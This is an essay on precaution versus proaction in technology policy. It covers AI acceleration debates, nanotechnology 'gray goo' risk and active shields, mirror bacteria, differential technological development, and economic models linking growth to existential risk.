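Steve Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, thought More's side should not stop at asking for obstacles to be removed. *The Proactionary Imperative*, which he and the legal scholar Veronika Lipińska published in 2014, gave transhumanism a proactionary programme that relied much less on the market. A reviewer praised the book for taking up questions of social justice that libertarian transhumanists tend to overlook, and for its "collectivist and democratic" approach to human enhancement. In the Breakthrough Institute interview *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, Fuller argues for a "proactionary state". He wants the state to take part in innovation, whereas More's principle mainly concerns when governments should leave inventors alone.

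In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Fuller calls Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treats risk as a threat rather than an opportunity. His model of a proactionary thinker is Herman Kahn, the Cold War strategist who planned for life after a nuclear war. Fuller thinks societies should imagine that some catastrophes have already happened and redesign themselves to carry on. He compares this to a vaccine and gives the internet as an example, because the American military wanted communications that would survive an attack.

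This is reasonable advice about disasters that leave survivors. Fuller says he has these in mind because he considers the death of a large part of humanity much more likely than the death of all of it. But Bostrom's category excludes such disasters, so the advice doesn't address the risks he was writing about. Fuller's remark that the Cold War "succeeded on its own terms" is also weak evidence, because only people whose cold war had not become an all-out war would be alive to make it.

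His better argument is that people often adapt to a technology by coming to want the world it has made, so later generations may welcome a change that their grandparents would have called a disaster. People living through some of what Bostrom classes as "shrieks" or "whimpers" could see them that way, but the argument doesn't apply to his "bangs".

### Precaution only for catastrophes

An obvious compromise is to let people experiment freely with ordinary risks and be strict about catastrophic ones. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended a version of this in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He rejects the strong precautionary principle because regulation and inaction both carry risks, so a rule against taking risks forbids both. He makes an exception where an outcome may be catastrophic and regulators cannot assign it a probability. He thinks they should then lean towards the option whose worst case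 is least bad, taking into account what they would give up by choosing it.

In a 2014 paper, Nassim Taleb and four co-authors argued that the precautionary principle should apply only where there is a risk of ruin, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and cannot be undone. They consider ordinary risk management good enough for local damage, but where ruin is possible, they place the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed. Fuller uses Taleb's idea of "antifragility", the capacity to gain from shocks, to argue against precaution, though Taleb does not extend the idea to shocks that allow no recovery.

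Both proposals would allow the detergent and probably stop the second invention, a better result than under either the Wingspread statement or More's principle. Much then depends on which risks go into the special category. Taleb and his colleagues include genetically modified crops, while More sees them as a way to feed poor countries.

A deeper problem arises when both choices could lead to ruin. Suppose the life-saving invention is also the only defence against a plague that could kill everyone. The worst case is then extinction whether or not people build it, so comparing worst cases can't settle the choice, and a rule against any chance of ruin would forbid both options. The only way to decide is to ask which disaster is more likely, which leads back to Bostrom's footnote. The example is not far-fetched, since Joy's critics were already arguing that a ban would delay defences.

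### The same argument about AI

In January 2026 More debated AI online with three other veterans of the Extropians mailing list, where transhumanists had argued about these questions in the 1990s. One was Yudkowsky, who had once been enthusiastic about superintelligence. Natasha Vita-More, another participant, had complained in the invitation that the debate had shrunk to "total prohibition or unquestioned acceleration" (Vita-More 2025, *AI and Human Change*).

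Yudkowsky, whose slogan is "If anyone builds it, everyone dies", wants a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) likewise calls for "an international ban on the development of more powerful AI systems". Both are calls for relinquishment, as Joy's was, but with a clearer target.

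More replied that everyone alive is already dying of old age and that advanced AI could help, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose reporter openly takes the pro-AI side. Bostrom had made a similar case for speed in *Transhumanist Values* (2003), though the essay also calls global security "nonnegotiable". He pointed out that 150,000 people die every day without access to the technologies he hoped for. That is about 55 million a year, or 0.9% of the six billion people then alive. Even if the technology would have saved them all and only living people count, a year's delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

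Yudkowsky's opponents also preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards to the near-perfect safety he demanded. If three independent safeguards each miss one failure in ten, only one failure in a thousand gets past all three. But the misses would probably be far from independent if a superintelligence were looking for gaps.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a later, blunter version of More's position. Its supporters, who began organising online around 2022, want AI and other technology to advance as fast as possible. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a sympathiser, listed the precautionary principle among the enemies in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) and argued that slowing AI down would cause deaths. More also warns about lost benefits, but his principle at least includes a procedure for deciding when a restriction is justified.

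Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI beware binary thinking*, criticised More for implying that the only options were stopping and hurrying. The computer scientist Mark S. Miller shares many of Yudkowsky's long-term goals but opposes his treaty. He argues that a pause would make a "singleton" (a world under a single dominant power, in this case a superintelligence) more likely. According to the account of their debate in the Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, Miller sees this as the greatest danger. Yudkowsky and Miller are each trying to prevent a disaster that might be permanent, so a rule that simply favours caution cannot settle their disagreement.

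## Active shields against nanotechnology, and why the risk lost its priority

Some of Joy's critics said that a ban on nanotechnology would delay the defences against it. The most ambitious of those defences was the active shield, a proposed worldwide system that would detect and destroy dangerous self-replicating nanomachines. In 2002 Bostrom expected nanotechnology weapons to be developed before the shield.

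Bostrom feared that self-replicating robots could eat the biosphere, poison it, burn it or block out the sun. He thought careful engineers could prevent accidents by avoiding self-replication altogether, keeping the robots in sealed containers, or designing them so that almost any mutation would stop them working.

Bostrom was less sure that armies would be so careful. Governments could in principle have used nuclear technology only for reactors, yet they built huge arsenals and kept them on hair-trigger alert, which created a risk of accidental war. A government might also leave its weapons slightly out of control on purpose, to make a threat more frightening. He therefore expected military use to blur the difference between accident and misuse.

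### Drexler's shield

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book Freitas wrote with Ralph Merkle, lists writers in every decade since the 1910s who worried that self-replicating machines might escape human control. The engineer K. Eric Drexler gave this fear its modern form in *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he imagined tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" that would spread like pollen and turn the biosphere to dust within days.

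Drexler did not think treaties could deal with this, because he doubted that anyone could verify limits on nanotechnology. He proposed an automated defence instead, which Bostrom describes as a "global nanotech immune system". Defensive machines would already be in place throughout the environment, as white blood cells are in the body, and would recognise and destroy a dangerous replicator before it had multiplied very far.

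Drexler defined an active shield as any automated or semi-automated system "designed to protect without threatening", and explained the idea with missile defence. An ordinary defence that can shoot down missiles can also destroy the enemy's defences or blockade space, so the other side has reason to fear it. Drexler's version would fire only when it detected a massive flight of missiles, would be unable to tell whose missiles they were, and would not take daily orders from generals. It would protect both sides, as a mountain range does.

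Bostrom suggested that the democracies could build active shields alone and let other countries inspect the key designs and components, or build them jointly with their rivals. Inspectors could learn what a shield would do without learning how to make one.

Missile defence is an easier case, though, because a thousand missiles rising at once are unmistakable. A shield against nanotechnology would have to pick out a replicator the size of a bacterium from the trillions of real bacteria in each cubic metre of topsoil.

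### Freitas's numbers

Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, worked out how fast such an attack could go and whether anyone would notice in time. His paper was titled *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas 2000), where "ecophagy" means eating the environment. He presented it as a first attempt at a quantitative assessment and cited Joy's essay as one of the discussions that had made it necessary.

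He estimates that the simplest machine able to digest living matter of every kind would have about 70 million atoms, weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg and copy itself in about 100 seconds. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes. All life on Earth weighs roughly 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, and 23% of that is carbon, the main building material, so the machines could reach a total mass of about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg. If the population grows exponentially from a single machine, this takes

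t = τ ln(M/M₀) = 100 s × ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ / 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 7,600 s

where τ is the replication time, M₀ the mass of the first machine and M the final mass. That is a little over two hours.

The machines would also need time to spread. Drifting at an average wind speed of 10 metres per second, they would take about a month to cover the globe from one release site, but only 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced sites. Distance therefore protects fairly well against an accident but poorly against an attacker who prepares many release sites.

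Freitas relies mainly on heat. With foreseeable methods, building a kilogram of nanomachines would give off about 100 megajoules. The Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, and at a given temperature it can radiate only so much. If the machines are to keep the planet no hotter than a temperature T, their last doubling, in which they consume the remaining half of the biosphere, must take at least

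t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − P)

Here E is the heat released in that doubling, R the Earth's radius, ε how efficiently its surface radiates, σ a physical constant and P the sunlight it absorbs. Freitas gets about 20 months for a warming of about 4°C, which he thought was near the threshold for immediate detection. Faster machines would run hotter and be detected sooner. If they heated the surface past 100°C, they would boil the organisms they were consuming.

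This is reassuring only if the figure of 100 megajoules is about right. Drexler thought nearly reversible chemistry might in theory need as little as 0.1 megajoules. The time is proportional to the heat, so an improvement of that size would cut 20 months to less than 15 hours. Freitas answers that nobody has a design that could do this, and that natural enzymes, after eons of evolution, still need around 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. That is a reasonable answer for early machines, but a much weaker one for the mature machines Bostrom was worried about.

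Another of Freitas's scenarios leaves much less time to respond. Airborne machines might copy themselves using gases from the air and power from sunlight, until they blocked out the sun. He calculates that they could block 1% of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after two, which leaves about three and a half hours between the first dimming and darkness. Better dust monitors might give earlier warning. His remedy is to launch 88 kg of defensive robots from each of a million sites. The robots would carry a fine mesh and sweep the whole atmosphere in about a day. They would not copy themselves, so they could not multiply out of control.

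An attack is hardest to stop if the machines multiply quietly before they start to destroy. While they are multiplying, the defenders have several advantages, including that breaking a complicated machine takes less effort than building one. Once the destruction starts, only preparation is still fully effective. Freitas therefore considers inspecting every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. This would take 10²¹ robots, though they would fit into 1,000 cubic metres and use only about 10 gigawatts of power.

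Freitas concludes that vigilant monitoring would probably catch every kind of attack he examined early enough to stop it. But somebody would have to build the monitors and defensive robots before an attack, using technology as advanced as the attacker's. Freitas shows that a shield might work if it were ready in time, but he doesn't show that it would be.

He made three recommendations:

1. An immediate international moratorium on building artificial life in non-biological hardware, by which he meant autonomous replicators that forage for themselves. Software simulations could continue.
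2. Continuous infrared surveillance of the Earth's surface by satellite, to look for unexplained hot spots.
3. A long-term research programme on countermeasures, leading eventually to defensive nanorobots and a worldwide system of local monitoring.

The moratorium is a small part of the relinquishment Joy proposed, and it describes what to prohibit, which Joy had not done. It would also have burdened industry very little, since nobody was building foraging replicators and hardly anyone had a reason to.

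The paper reached an online mailing list in May 2000. In a post to the list, *Freitas on Gray Goo*, the computer scientist Hal Finney (2000) thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate full of generalities, but he had several concerns. A follow-up message pointed out that even if the paper were right in every detail, that would not prove there was a safe path to nanotechnology, because long before anyone could attack the biosphere, armies would have fighter jets made of diamond-like materials and enormous numbers of nuclear weapons.

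### The arms race

*Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, develops that objection more fully. It is the source of Bostrom's warning that a defence against replicators might not be enough, because states with nanotechnology could still destroy each other in a war.

Gubrud thought nanotechnology would produce two kinds of instability described in Cold War strategy. An arms race is unstable if a country gains a real advantage by getting ahead of its rival, so that neither dares to hold back. A crisis is unstable if whoever strikes first gains a real advantage in the fighting.

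Factories that copy themselves would create the arms race. Gubrud supposed that they might double in number every 15 minutes or so, which would allow a country to turn most of its available raw materials into weapons within about a day. A rival that started an hour late would be four doublings behind and outnumbered 16 to one. A government that waited to confirm a report of rearmament might already have lost by the time it did.

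The first-strike problem comes from crowding. In the oceans and in space, where neither side owns the territory, the two forces would mingle. As their numbers grew, opposing weapons would be closer together and take less time to hit. A side that attacked everywhere at once could destroy much of the other's force before an order to retaliate arrived, because the order cannot travel faster than light.

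Gubrud had little interest in gray goo. He thought a freely replicating germ that killed people with certain genes would be dangerous to its makers, probably easy to defend against, and useless against an enemy whose military didn't depend on people. A shield built to catch foraging replicators would not stop the weapons he feared, and a country that felt safe behind its defences might be more tempted to strike.

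His argument assumes rivals of roughly equal strength, and he admits that nuclear deterrence might hold until nanotechnology was very refined. The scenario also depends on factories working as fast as he supposes. Still, Bostrom was right to take it seriously, because it could happen without terrorists, lunatics or anyone wanting the world to end.

### What could go wrong with a shield

False alarms are the most basic difficulty. Freitas's yearly inspection of every cell would require about 10¹⁹ examinations a second. Even if the robots made only one mistake in a thousand trillion, they would raise 10,000 false alarms every second. This might not matter if each alarm killed a single cell, but it would be a serious problem if the alarms set off the prompt, massive response that Freitas wanted. There would also be far too many alarms for people to confirm each one.

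Drexler didn't trust generals to control active shields, so his proposal left them out. In 2004 Nanotechnology Now, a website about the field, objected that the shields would be weapons of mass destruction controlled by non-human intelligences, with an unacceptable risk of computer error or "malevolent intent".

Joy had already made the biological version of this complaint in his essay, where he warned that a shield that worked like an immune system might develop an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere it was supposed to protect. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he was no happier with nanoshields after reading Freitas. The book replies that a ban would mostly hold back the defenders. That is a reason to develop a shield, but it doesn't address the danger from the shield itself.

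The people who control an active shield could also abuse it. Drexler's missile defence has a narrow trigger that inspectors can check, but a shield against replicators would need regular updates as attackers changed their designs, and whoever wrote the updates could add a new target. By then the shield would have machines in every field, house and human body. Drexler hoped that open institutions with "great built-in inertia" would prevent abuse, but inertia would also make it harder to keep up with new threats.

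### Why the risk lost its priority

For several years after 2002, people who studied catastrophes went on treating nanotechnology as one of the worst. In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute asked participants at its conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford to estimate what various dangers would do before 2100. The median answers for nanotechnology and AI were these:

| Danger | At least a million deaths | At least a billion deaths | Human extinction |
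|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

The survey was informal, and everyone who answered had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes. Their figures were personal guesses about technologies that did not exist. The table shows what a small community believed in 2008, which was that nanotechnology weapons were as likely as AI to cause extinction and more likely to kill a billion people.

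Twelve years later, in *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at one in ten over the next century. He gave no separate estimate for nanotechnology.

Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, made the best-known attack on the idea. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that an assembler could not build things atom by atom because its "fingers" would be too fat to fit into the space where a reaction takes place, and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, already guide reactions by holding molecules in position, and he proposed to do something similar with artificial machinery.

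*Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange between them in December 2003, in which Smalley focused on the comparison. He said that enzymes work in water, and that water-based chemistry cannot make the hard, dry materials Drexler wanted. Drexler answered that his machines would move reactive molecules together mechanically, without enzymes or water. Smalley considered this wishful thinking about chemistry, and accused Drexler of frightening children.

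Smalley was right that Drexler had not shown that the chemistry would work in general. But Smalley had not proved that it couldn't, and his "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" objections applied to a device Drexler had not described. The exchange probably damaged the idea's reputation more than its substance. A committee of the US National Research Council was more careful, concluding in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict what such manufacturing systems could do.

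Safer designs had a more definite but narrower effect. In 2004 Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued in the journal *Nanotechnology* that manufacturers would not need free-roaming replicators. A desktop factory with its machinery fixed in place could make products, including another factory, from purified chemicals. None of its parts could move off on their own and run on materials from the environment. An earlier version of the idea appeared in *Engines of Creation*. As the Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* explains, the public would get machines that could make only approved products, so people could have cheap goods without breaking safety rules.

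This answers the fear of gray goo rather well, since an engineer has to make a special effort to build a machine that can forage. It does little about deliberate misuse, the danger Bostrom had placed first. Someone who wants to destroy the biosphere will make that effort, and the armies Gubrud described could build their weapons in the sort of factory that Phoenix and Drexler recommended.

Slow progress explains much more of the risk's loss of priority. Gubrud wrote in 1997 that there was no race to build assemblers and that "no one is even close". Years later, Kosal reviewed nanotechnology's strategic implications in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology* and found that the promised class of weapons that would change world politics "remains to be realized". The chemist Mark Ratner and Dan Ratner were more optimistic. They described nanotechnology as immature but "minutes from dawn" in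 an article printed just before *The stealth threat*, an interview with Drexler in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

Meanwhile, the policy debate had turned to the new materials now called nanotechnology. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* found a broad consensus forming on only one policy question, the need to study whether nanoparticles harmed health and the environment. It called this "low-hanging fruit". The Pari Center's *Nanotechnology And Mass Destruction*, however, argued that fears of new weapons were valid and urged the arms-control community to address them.

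Funders had to define the older idea again. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, adopted the term "atomically precise manufacturing" and excluded carbon nanotubes and DNA origami, because neither lets anyone manufacture large objects to order. It described its understanding of molecular nanotechnology, in Drexler's original sense, as "highly limited". Open Philanthropy's (2015) notes on its conversation with Drexler separate the abilities he described in *Engines of Creation* from those in *Nanosystems*, his later technical book, and people who criticized one set did not necessarily criticize the other.

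By then Drexler himself was working on AI risk. The EA Forum's *Eric Drexler* records that he became a senior research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, where he developed an approach called Comprehensive AI Services. Few people worry about extinction, and it made sense for them to focus on the technology that was actually advancing.

The risk lost its priority because people now expect assemblers to arrive later. Nobody has shown that assemblers cannot work, or that a defence would be ready before they were. The later date justifies putting additional money into other work, but it is weak evidence that the danger was imaginary. If AI systems began to speed up the chemistry, it would no longer justify that choice.

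### Mirror bacteria

Smalley had insisted that precise molecular machinery like that found in cells needs water. In December 2024, 38 scientists, with the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala as first author, warned in *Science* about a self-replicator that would operate in water.

Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Natural proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and natural DNA twists to the right. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Its chemistry would work just as well, but immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, and might not detect it. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest it. The authors feared that a mirror bacterium could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants,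 and thought it might spread through the environment with little to stop it.

A mirror bacterium would also have limited food, because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness. It would have to live on nutrients that have no handedness or make its own food from sunlight. The authors thought that some strains could manage this, but that nobody could build one for at least another ten years.

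Mirror bacteria closely resemble gray goo. Both would be small replicators that live off the environment, with no natural enemies and no ready defence against them. But biologists could describe a route to mirror bacteria from methods they already used, whereas nobody had a comparable route to an assembler. Some of those who gave the warning had been working towards mirror cells themselves, including Adamala, who stopped that work.

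They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for the attempt. This puts the burden of proof on the builder, as the Wingspread statement would, but it covers only one kind of organism, whose benefits are small. In June 2025 scientists and policy specialists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris to discuss how to put the recommendations into practice. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* listed mirror life among the threats when it reset its Doomsday Clock in January 2026.

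There is less agreement about where the work should stop. Individual mirror molecules are harmless and could make good drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly, and the warning supports continuing that research. A mirror ribosome would make such drugs much easier to produce, but it would also be one of the largest steps towards a living mirror cell.

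## Differential technological development: changing the order in which technologies arrive

Bostrom's policy of differential technological development would slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially defences. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria wanted a narrower version of this, holding back one dangerous organism while useful research on mirror molecules went ahead.

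### Why bans leak

Bostrom doubts that bans on profitable technologies can hold. The world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, so fully enforcing a ban would be extremely difficult, at least for a technology that needs no rare materials or large factories. Imperfect enforcement is often good enough. The ozone layer can survive a few factories that keep making ozone-destroying chemicals, for example, but a single escape by a robot that can copy itself in the wild might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

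The record of past bans mostly supports Bostrom. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg reviews many of them in *Differential Technology Development* and concludes that none was completely effective. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for it. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of advanced encryption and largely failed, because code is easy to copy. Bans on blinding lasers and human cloning have held up better, but few people wanted either technology. Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because the materials are hard to make.

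Several of them did slow a technology down, though, which is all Bostrom's alternative requires. He argues that even if people cannot stop technologies, they can influence how fast they develop and potentially the order in which they arrive. For nanotechnology, he wants defences such as active shields in place before many independent powers can attack. In biotechnology, he would promote vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible. He also favours technologies that help against many dangers at once, including superintelligence, surveillance and ways of making people smarter. In a footnote, he admits that criminals and dictators could use some of these too.

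If a development helps attack and defence equally, Bostrom calls it neutral from a security perspective, though it might still protect people against natural hazards. He makes an exception for advances by countries "we identify as responsible", which he counts as a gain because they increase "our technological superiority over our potential enemies".

This exception is the weakest part of the argument. Bostrom does not say who "we" are, and nearly every government considers itself responsible. A government's rivals will see its research as a threat and try to match it, which is how the arms races he fears start.

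### The 2019 version

Bostrom restated the principle in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

In 2002 Bostrom wanted to slow or speed up the "implementation" of technologies, which he changed to "development" in 2019. The 2019 version explicitly covers technologies that protect against natural risks. It also extends the principle to disasters that are not existential, down to those about as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people. It has no exception for responsible countries.

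Bostrom also answers the fatalist by arguing that timing matters even if people will eventually develop every technology they can. Ideally, protection against a dangerous technology arrives before the technology itself. If it arrives later, a shorter gap gives other countermeasures, "or luck", a better chance of preventing disaster in the meantime. Some scientists say that somebody else will make a discovery if they don't. Bostrom replies that their work presumably makes the discovery come sooner, and that if it doesn't, they are wasting their time and should stop anyway.

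Bostrom's example is using lasers to enrich uranium. If this became cheap and compact, it would be easier to make a nuclear bomb in secret, and he doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would make up for it. He suggests the world would be better off if enrichment somehow became harder.

Bostrom admits that the principle is difficult to apply. If protection is much harder to develop than the weapon, or if attackers keep the advantage however far technology advances, changing the order of development only buys time. For those cases he turns to policing and global governance.

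### The period of vulnerability

According to the 2019 essay, the period of vulnerability begins when somebody discovers an easy way to cause mass destruction, and ends when people can prevent unacceptable damage at a reasonable cost. It can also end if civilisation loses the ability to make the weapon. If that doesn't happen and no defence is possible, the period is permanent.

Suppose that the world runs a 2% risk of disaster per year while it is undefended. If h is this yearly hazard and T the length of the period in years, the chance of disaster is

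P = 1 − e^(−hT)

Over 20 years, P = 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. Over five years, P = 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. The table applies the formula to several policies, starting from a baseline in which the weapon arrives in year 10 and the defence in year 30.

| Policy | Weapon arrives | Defence arrives | Years undefended | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Year 10 | Year 30 | 20 | 33% |
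| Delay both by 5 years | Year 15 | Year 35 | 20 | 33% |
| Delay the weapon by 15 years | Year 25 | Year 30 | 5 | 9.5% |
| Bring the defence forward by 15 years | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5 | 9.5% |
| Delay the weapon by 15 years and the defence by 10 | Year 25 | Year 40 | 15 | 26% |
| Double the speed of all progress | Year 5 | Year 15 | 10 | 18% |

Delaying a dangerous technology and the defenses against it by the same amount postpones the danger without reducing it. The delay may still benefit the people who get five more years of safety, but a catastrophe is just as likely in the end.

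The fifth row is probably more realistic than the third, because researchers often have to understand a threat before they can defend against it. A policy that holds back the weapon may therefore hold back much of the work on the defence.

The 2% is an invented figure, and the yearly risk would probably rise as more people acquired the weapon. Shortening the period would then help even more than the table shows, because the later years would be the most dangerous.

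### Four kinds of technology

Bostrom divided technologies into dangerous and beneficial ones. Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, offered a more useful classification. In their summary of the paper, Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish four categories:

- Risk-increasing technologies do gradual, hidden harm or could cause a catastrophe. An engineered pathogen is an example.
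- Safety technologies make a risky technology less harmful by modifying it. Sandberg's examples include the locks that began to protect American nuclear weapons from misuse in the 1960s.
- Defensive technologies reduce the risk without changing its source, as a vaccine does.
- Substitute technologies provide similar benefits with less risk. Solar power can replace coal, for example.

The boundaries are not always clear. Sandberg counts seat belts and airbags as defensive technologies because they leave the basic car unchanged, but they are built into the car, so they would fit at least as well under safety.

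The idea of substitutes is the most valuable addition to Bostrom's account. According to Sandberg, bans tend to work when few people want the technology, and a good substitute makes people want it less. A substitute can therefore make a ban mostly hold when it would otherwise have been evaded.

Solar power is also the best evidence that people can speed up a technology on purpose in peacetime. Early versions were too expensive to compete, but governments and companies kept developing it. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total number shipped. Ten doublings at that rate reduce the price by 89%. The Manhattan and Apollo projects each probably brought their technology forward by at least a decade, but Sandberg considers them bad examples because a superpower in an arms race spent a noticeable part of its budget on them.

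Safety technologies can fail if they come late. Sandberg notes that the American military resented the locks on its nuclear weapons and was slow to use them properly, and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

Sandbrink and colleagues have grown more modest about the idea. Their 2022 working paper proposed a "principle" and claimed that it could still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology. The abstract of the revised preprint calls it "one lens" that may suggest policies to consider alongside others, and omits the claim about late use. They also renamed the paper, which *Science and Public Policy* published as *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024). Sandberg credits differential technological development to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, although Bostrom had set it out in full in 2002.

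### What if everything speeds up?

In the last row of the table, faster progress on everything, including weapons, surprisingly makes disaster less likely. Several economists have studied this effect in growth models.

Charles Jones published one of the first such models in 2016. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that inventors in his model can work on either conventional technology or safety technology. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so under certain conditions society shifts much of its effort into safety.

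Leopold Aschenbrenner took up the idea in a 2020 draft. He suggested that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to be willing to spend much on safety. Faster growth raises the risk at first but gets people through the dangerous period sooner. But if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and research quickly becomes less productive, a catastrophe may be unavoidable.

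Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a simpler model, in which the hazard at any moment depends only on the level of technology, A. The chance that humanity never suffers the catastrophe is e^(−X), where X is the total risk:

X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

Here δ(A) is the hazard at each level of technology and dA/dt is the speed at which society passes through that level. Moving twice as fast halves X, which raises the chance of survival from 37% to 61% if X was 1. If society stays forever at any level that still carries some risk, X becomes infinite and catastrophe is certain.

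If technology never becomes safe enough for X to be finite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary burst of speed cannot prevent it. A permanent acceleration sometimes can, if it makes X finite. The simple model gives no reason to expect that technology will become safer, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce the risk. If x is the fraction of possible consumption that the planner allows, then

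consumption = A·x

hazard = constant × A^α × x^β, where β > α > 0 and β > 1

In this model, better technology makes the world more dangerous unless the planner responds, but with a response people can be both safer and richer. Suppose that α is 1, β is 2 and technology improves fourfold. If the planner cuts x to about 35% of its former value, the hazard halves and people still consume about 41% more than before.

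Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that the best policy can then produce an "existential risk Kuznets curve". In economics, a Kuznets curve describes problems, such as pollution, that get worse as a country starts to grow and ease once it is rich. The result requires extra consumption to lose its value quickly enough as people get richer, but it does not require the planner to care much about the distant future.

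The case for speed is weaker when the danger comes from inventing itself. Suppose there are ten experiments, each with an independent 1% chance of ending the world. The chance of surviving all ten is about 90%, whether they take ten years or five. Stopping after five experiments would raise it to about 95%. Jones's 2016 paper included a "Russian roulette" model of this sort.

Rushing could also make each experiment more dangerous. In discussing the paper, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage about a hazard that rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. For example, if doubling the rate quadruples the yearly hazard, the experiments take half as long but the total risk doubles. Some finite rate of growth may then be the safest, though it is still above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk. The December 2025 abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's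 *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), describes the safest rate as "typically positive" and says it "may easily be high".

The planner is the least realistic part of this argument. In a forum discussion of the early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that fear of being conquered can drive a country to spend on dangerous technology however rich it is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise notes that people may fail to coordinate, and that if they lock in the values of a transformative AI before they understand the danger, they may never adopt the safety measures. These objections are serious because Bostrom's worst cases involve rivals who do not trust one another.

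Even if the model's assumptions hold, the result applies only to speeding everything up equally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology makes the world riskier while separate safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. If technology speeds up and the safety measures don't, the total risk can go from finite to infinite, and the chance of survival falls to zero. They also say that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. Their model is therefore a good argument against general stagnation but a weak one against Bostrom's recommendation to change the order in which technologies arrive.

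### Can anyone tell which technologies are dangerous?

A government that wants to change the order of inventions has to predict their effects. It is easy to change a technology's course early on, but hardly anyone can foresee its effects then. By the time the effects are obvious, companies and users depend on it. This is the Collingridge dilemma, and Bostrom cites David Collingridge when he admits that the principle is hard to apply.

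Even experts have badly misjudged the effects of new technologies. When somebody asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. The military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later used it to develop a stealth bomber.

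Sandberg replies that foresight is easier in some cases than others. Before anyone built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than ordinary weapons, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. People can also foresee problems when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. Cars spread slowly enough for engineers to learn from accidents and add seat belts. But a self-replicating weapon might do all its damage before anyone could learn from it.

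Quantum computers are a more encouraging case. A powerful enough one could break nearly all current encryption. Cryptographers know this in advance, so they are already working on codes that would withstand it. The threat is specific, the defence addresses it directly, and nobody has to predict what else quantum computers might do.

Most technologies are harder to classify, because the same knowledge can help people cause harm or prevent it. Scientists who make a pathogen more transmissible may learn how to stop a pandemic or start one. Calling biotechnology as a whole dangerous or protective therefore makes little sense, but a funder can still judge a particular project, and can often change how people use a technology without stopping it. For example, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. His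 2002 word "implementation" fits this proposal better than its replacement, because the proposal changes only who has access to the machine.

The balance between attack and defence can also change as a technology improves. Suppose a computer program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find the same fraction of them. The defenders repair every flaw they find, so the attackers can use only those that the defenders missed.

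| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attackers can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | About 1 |

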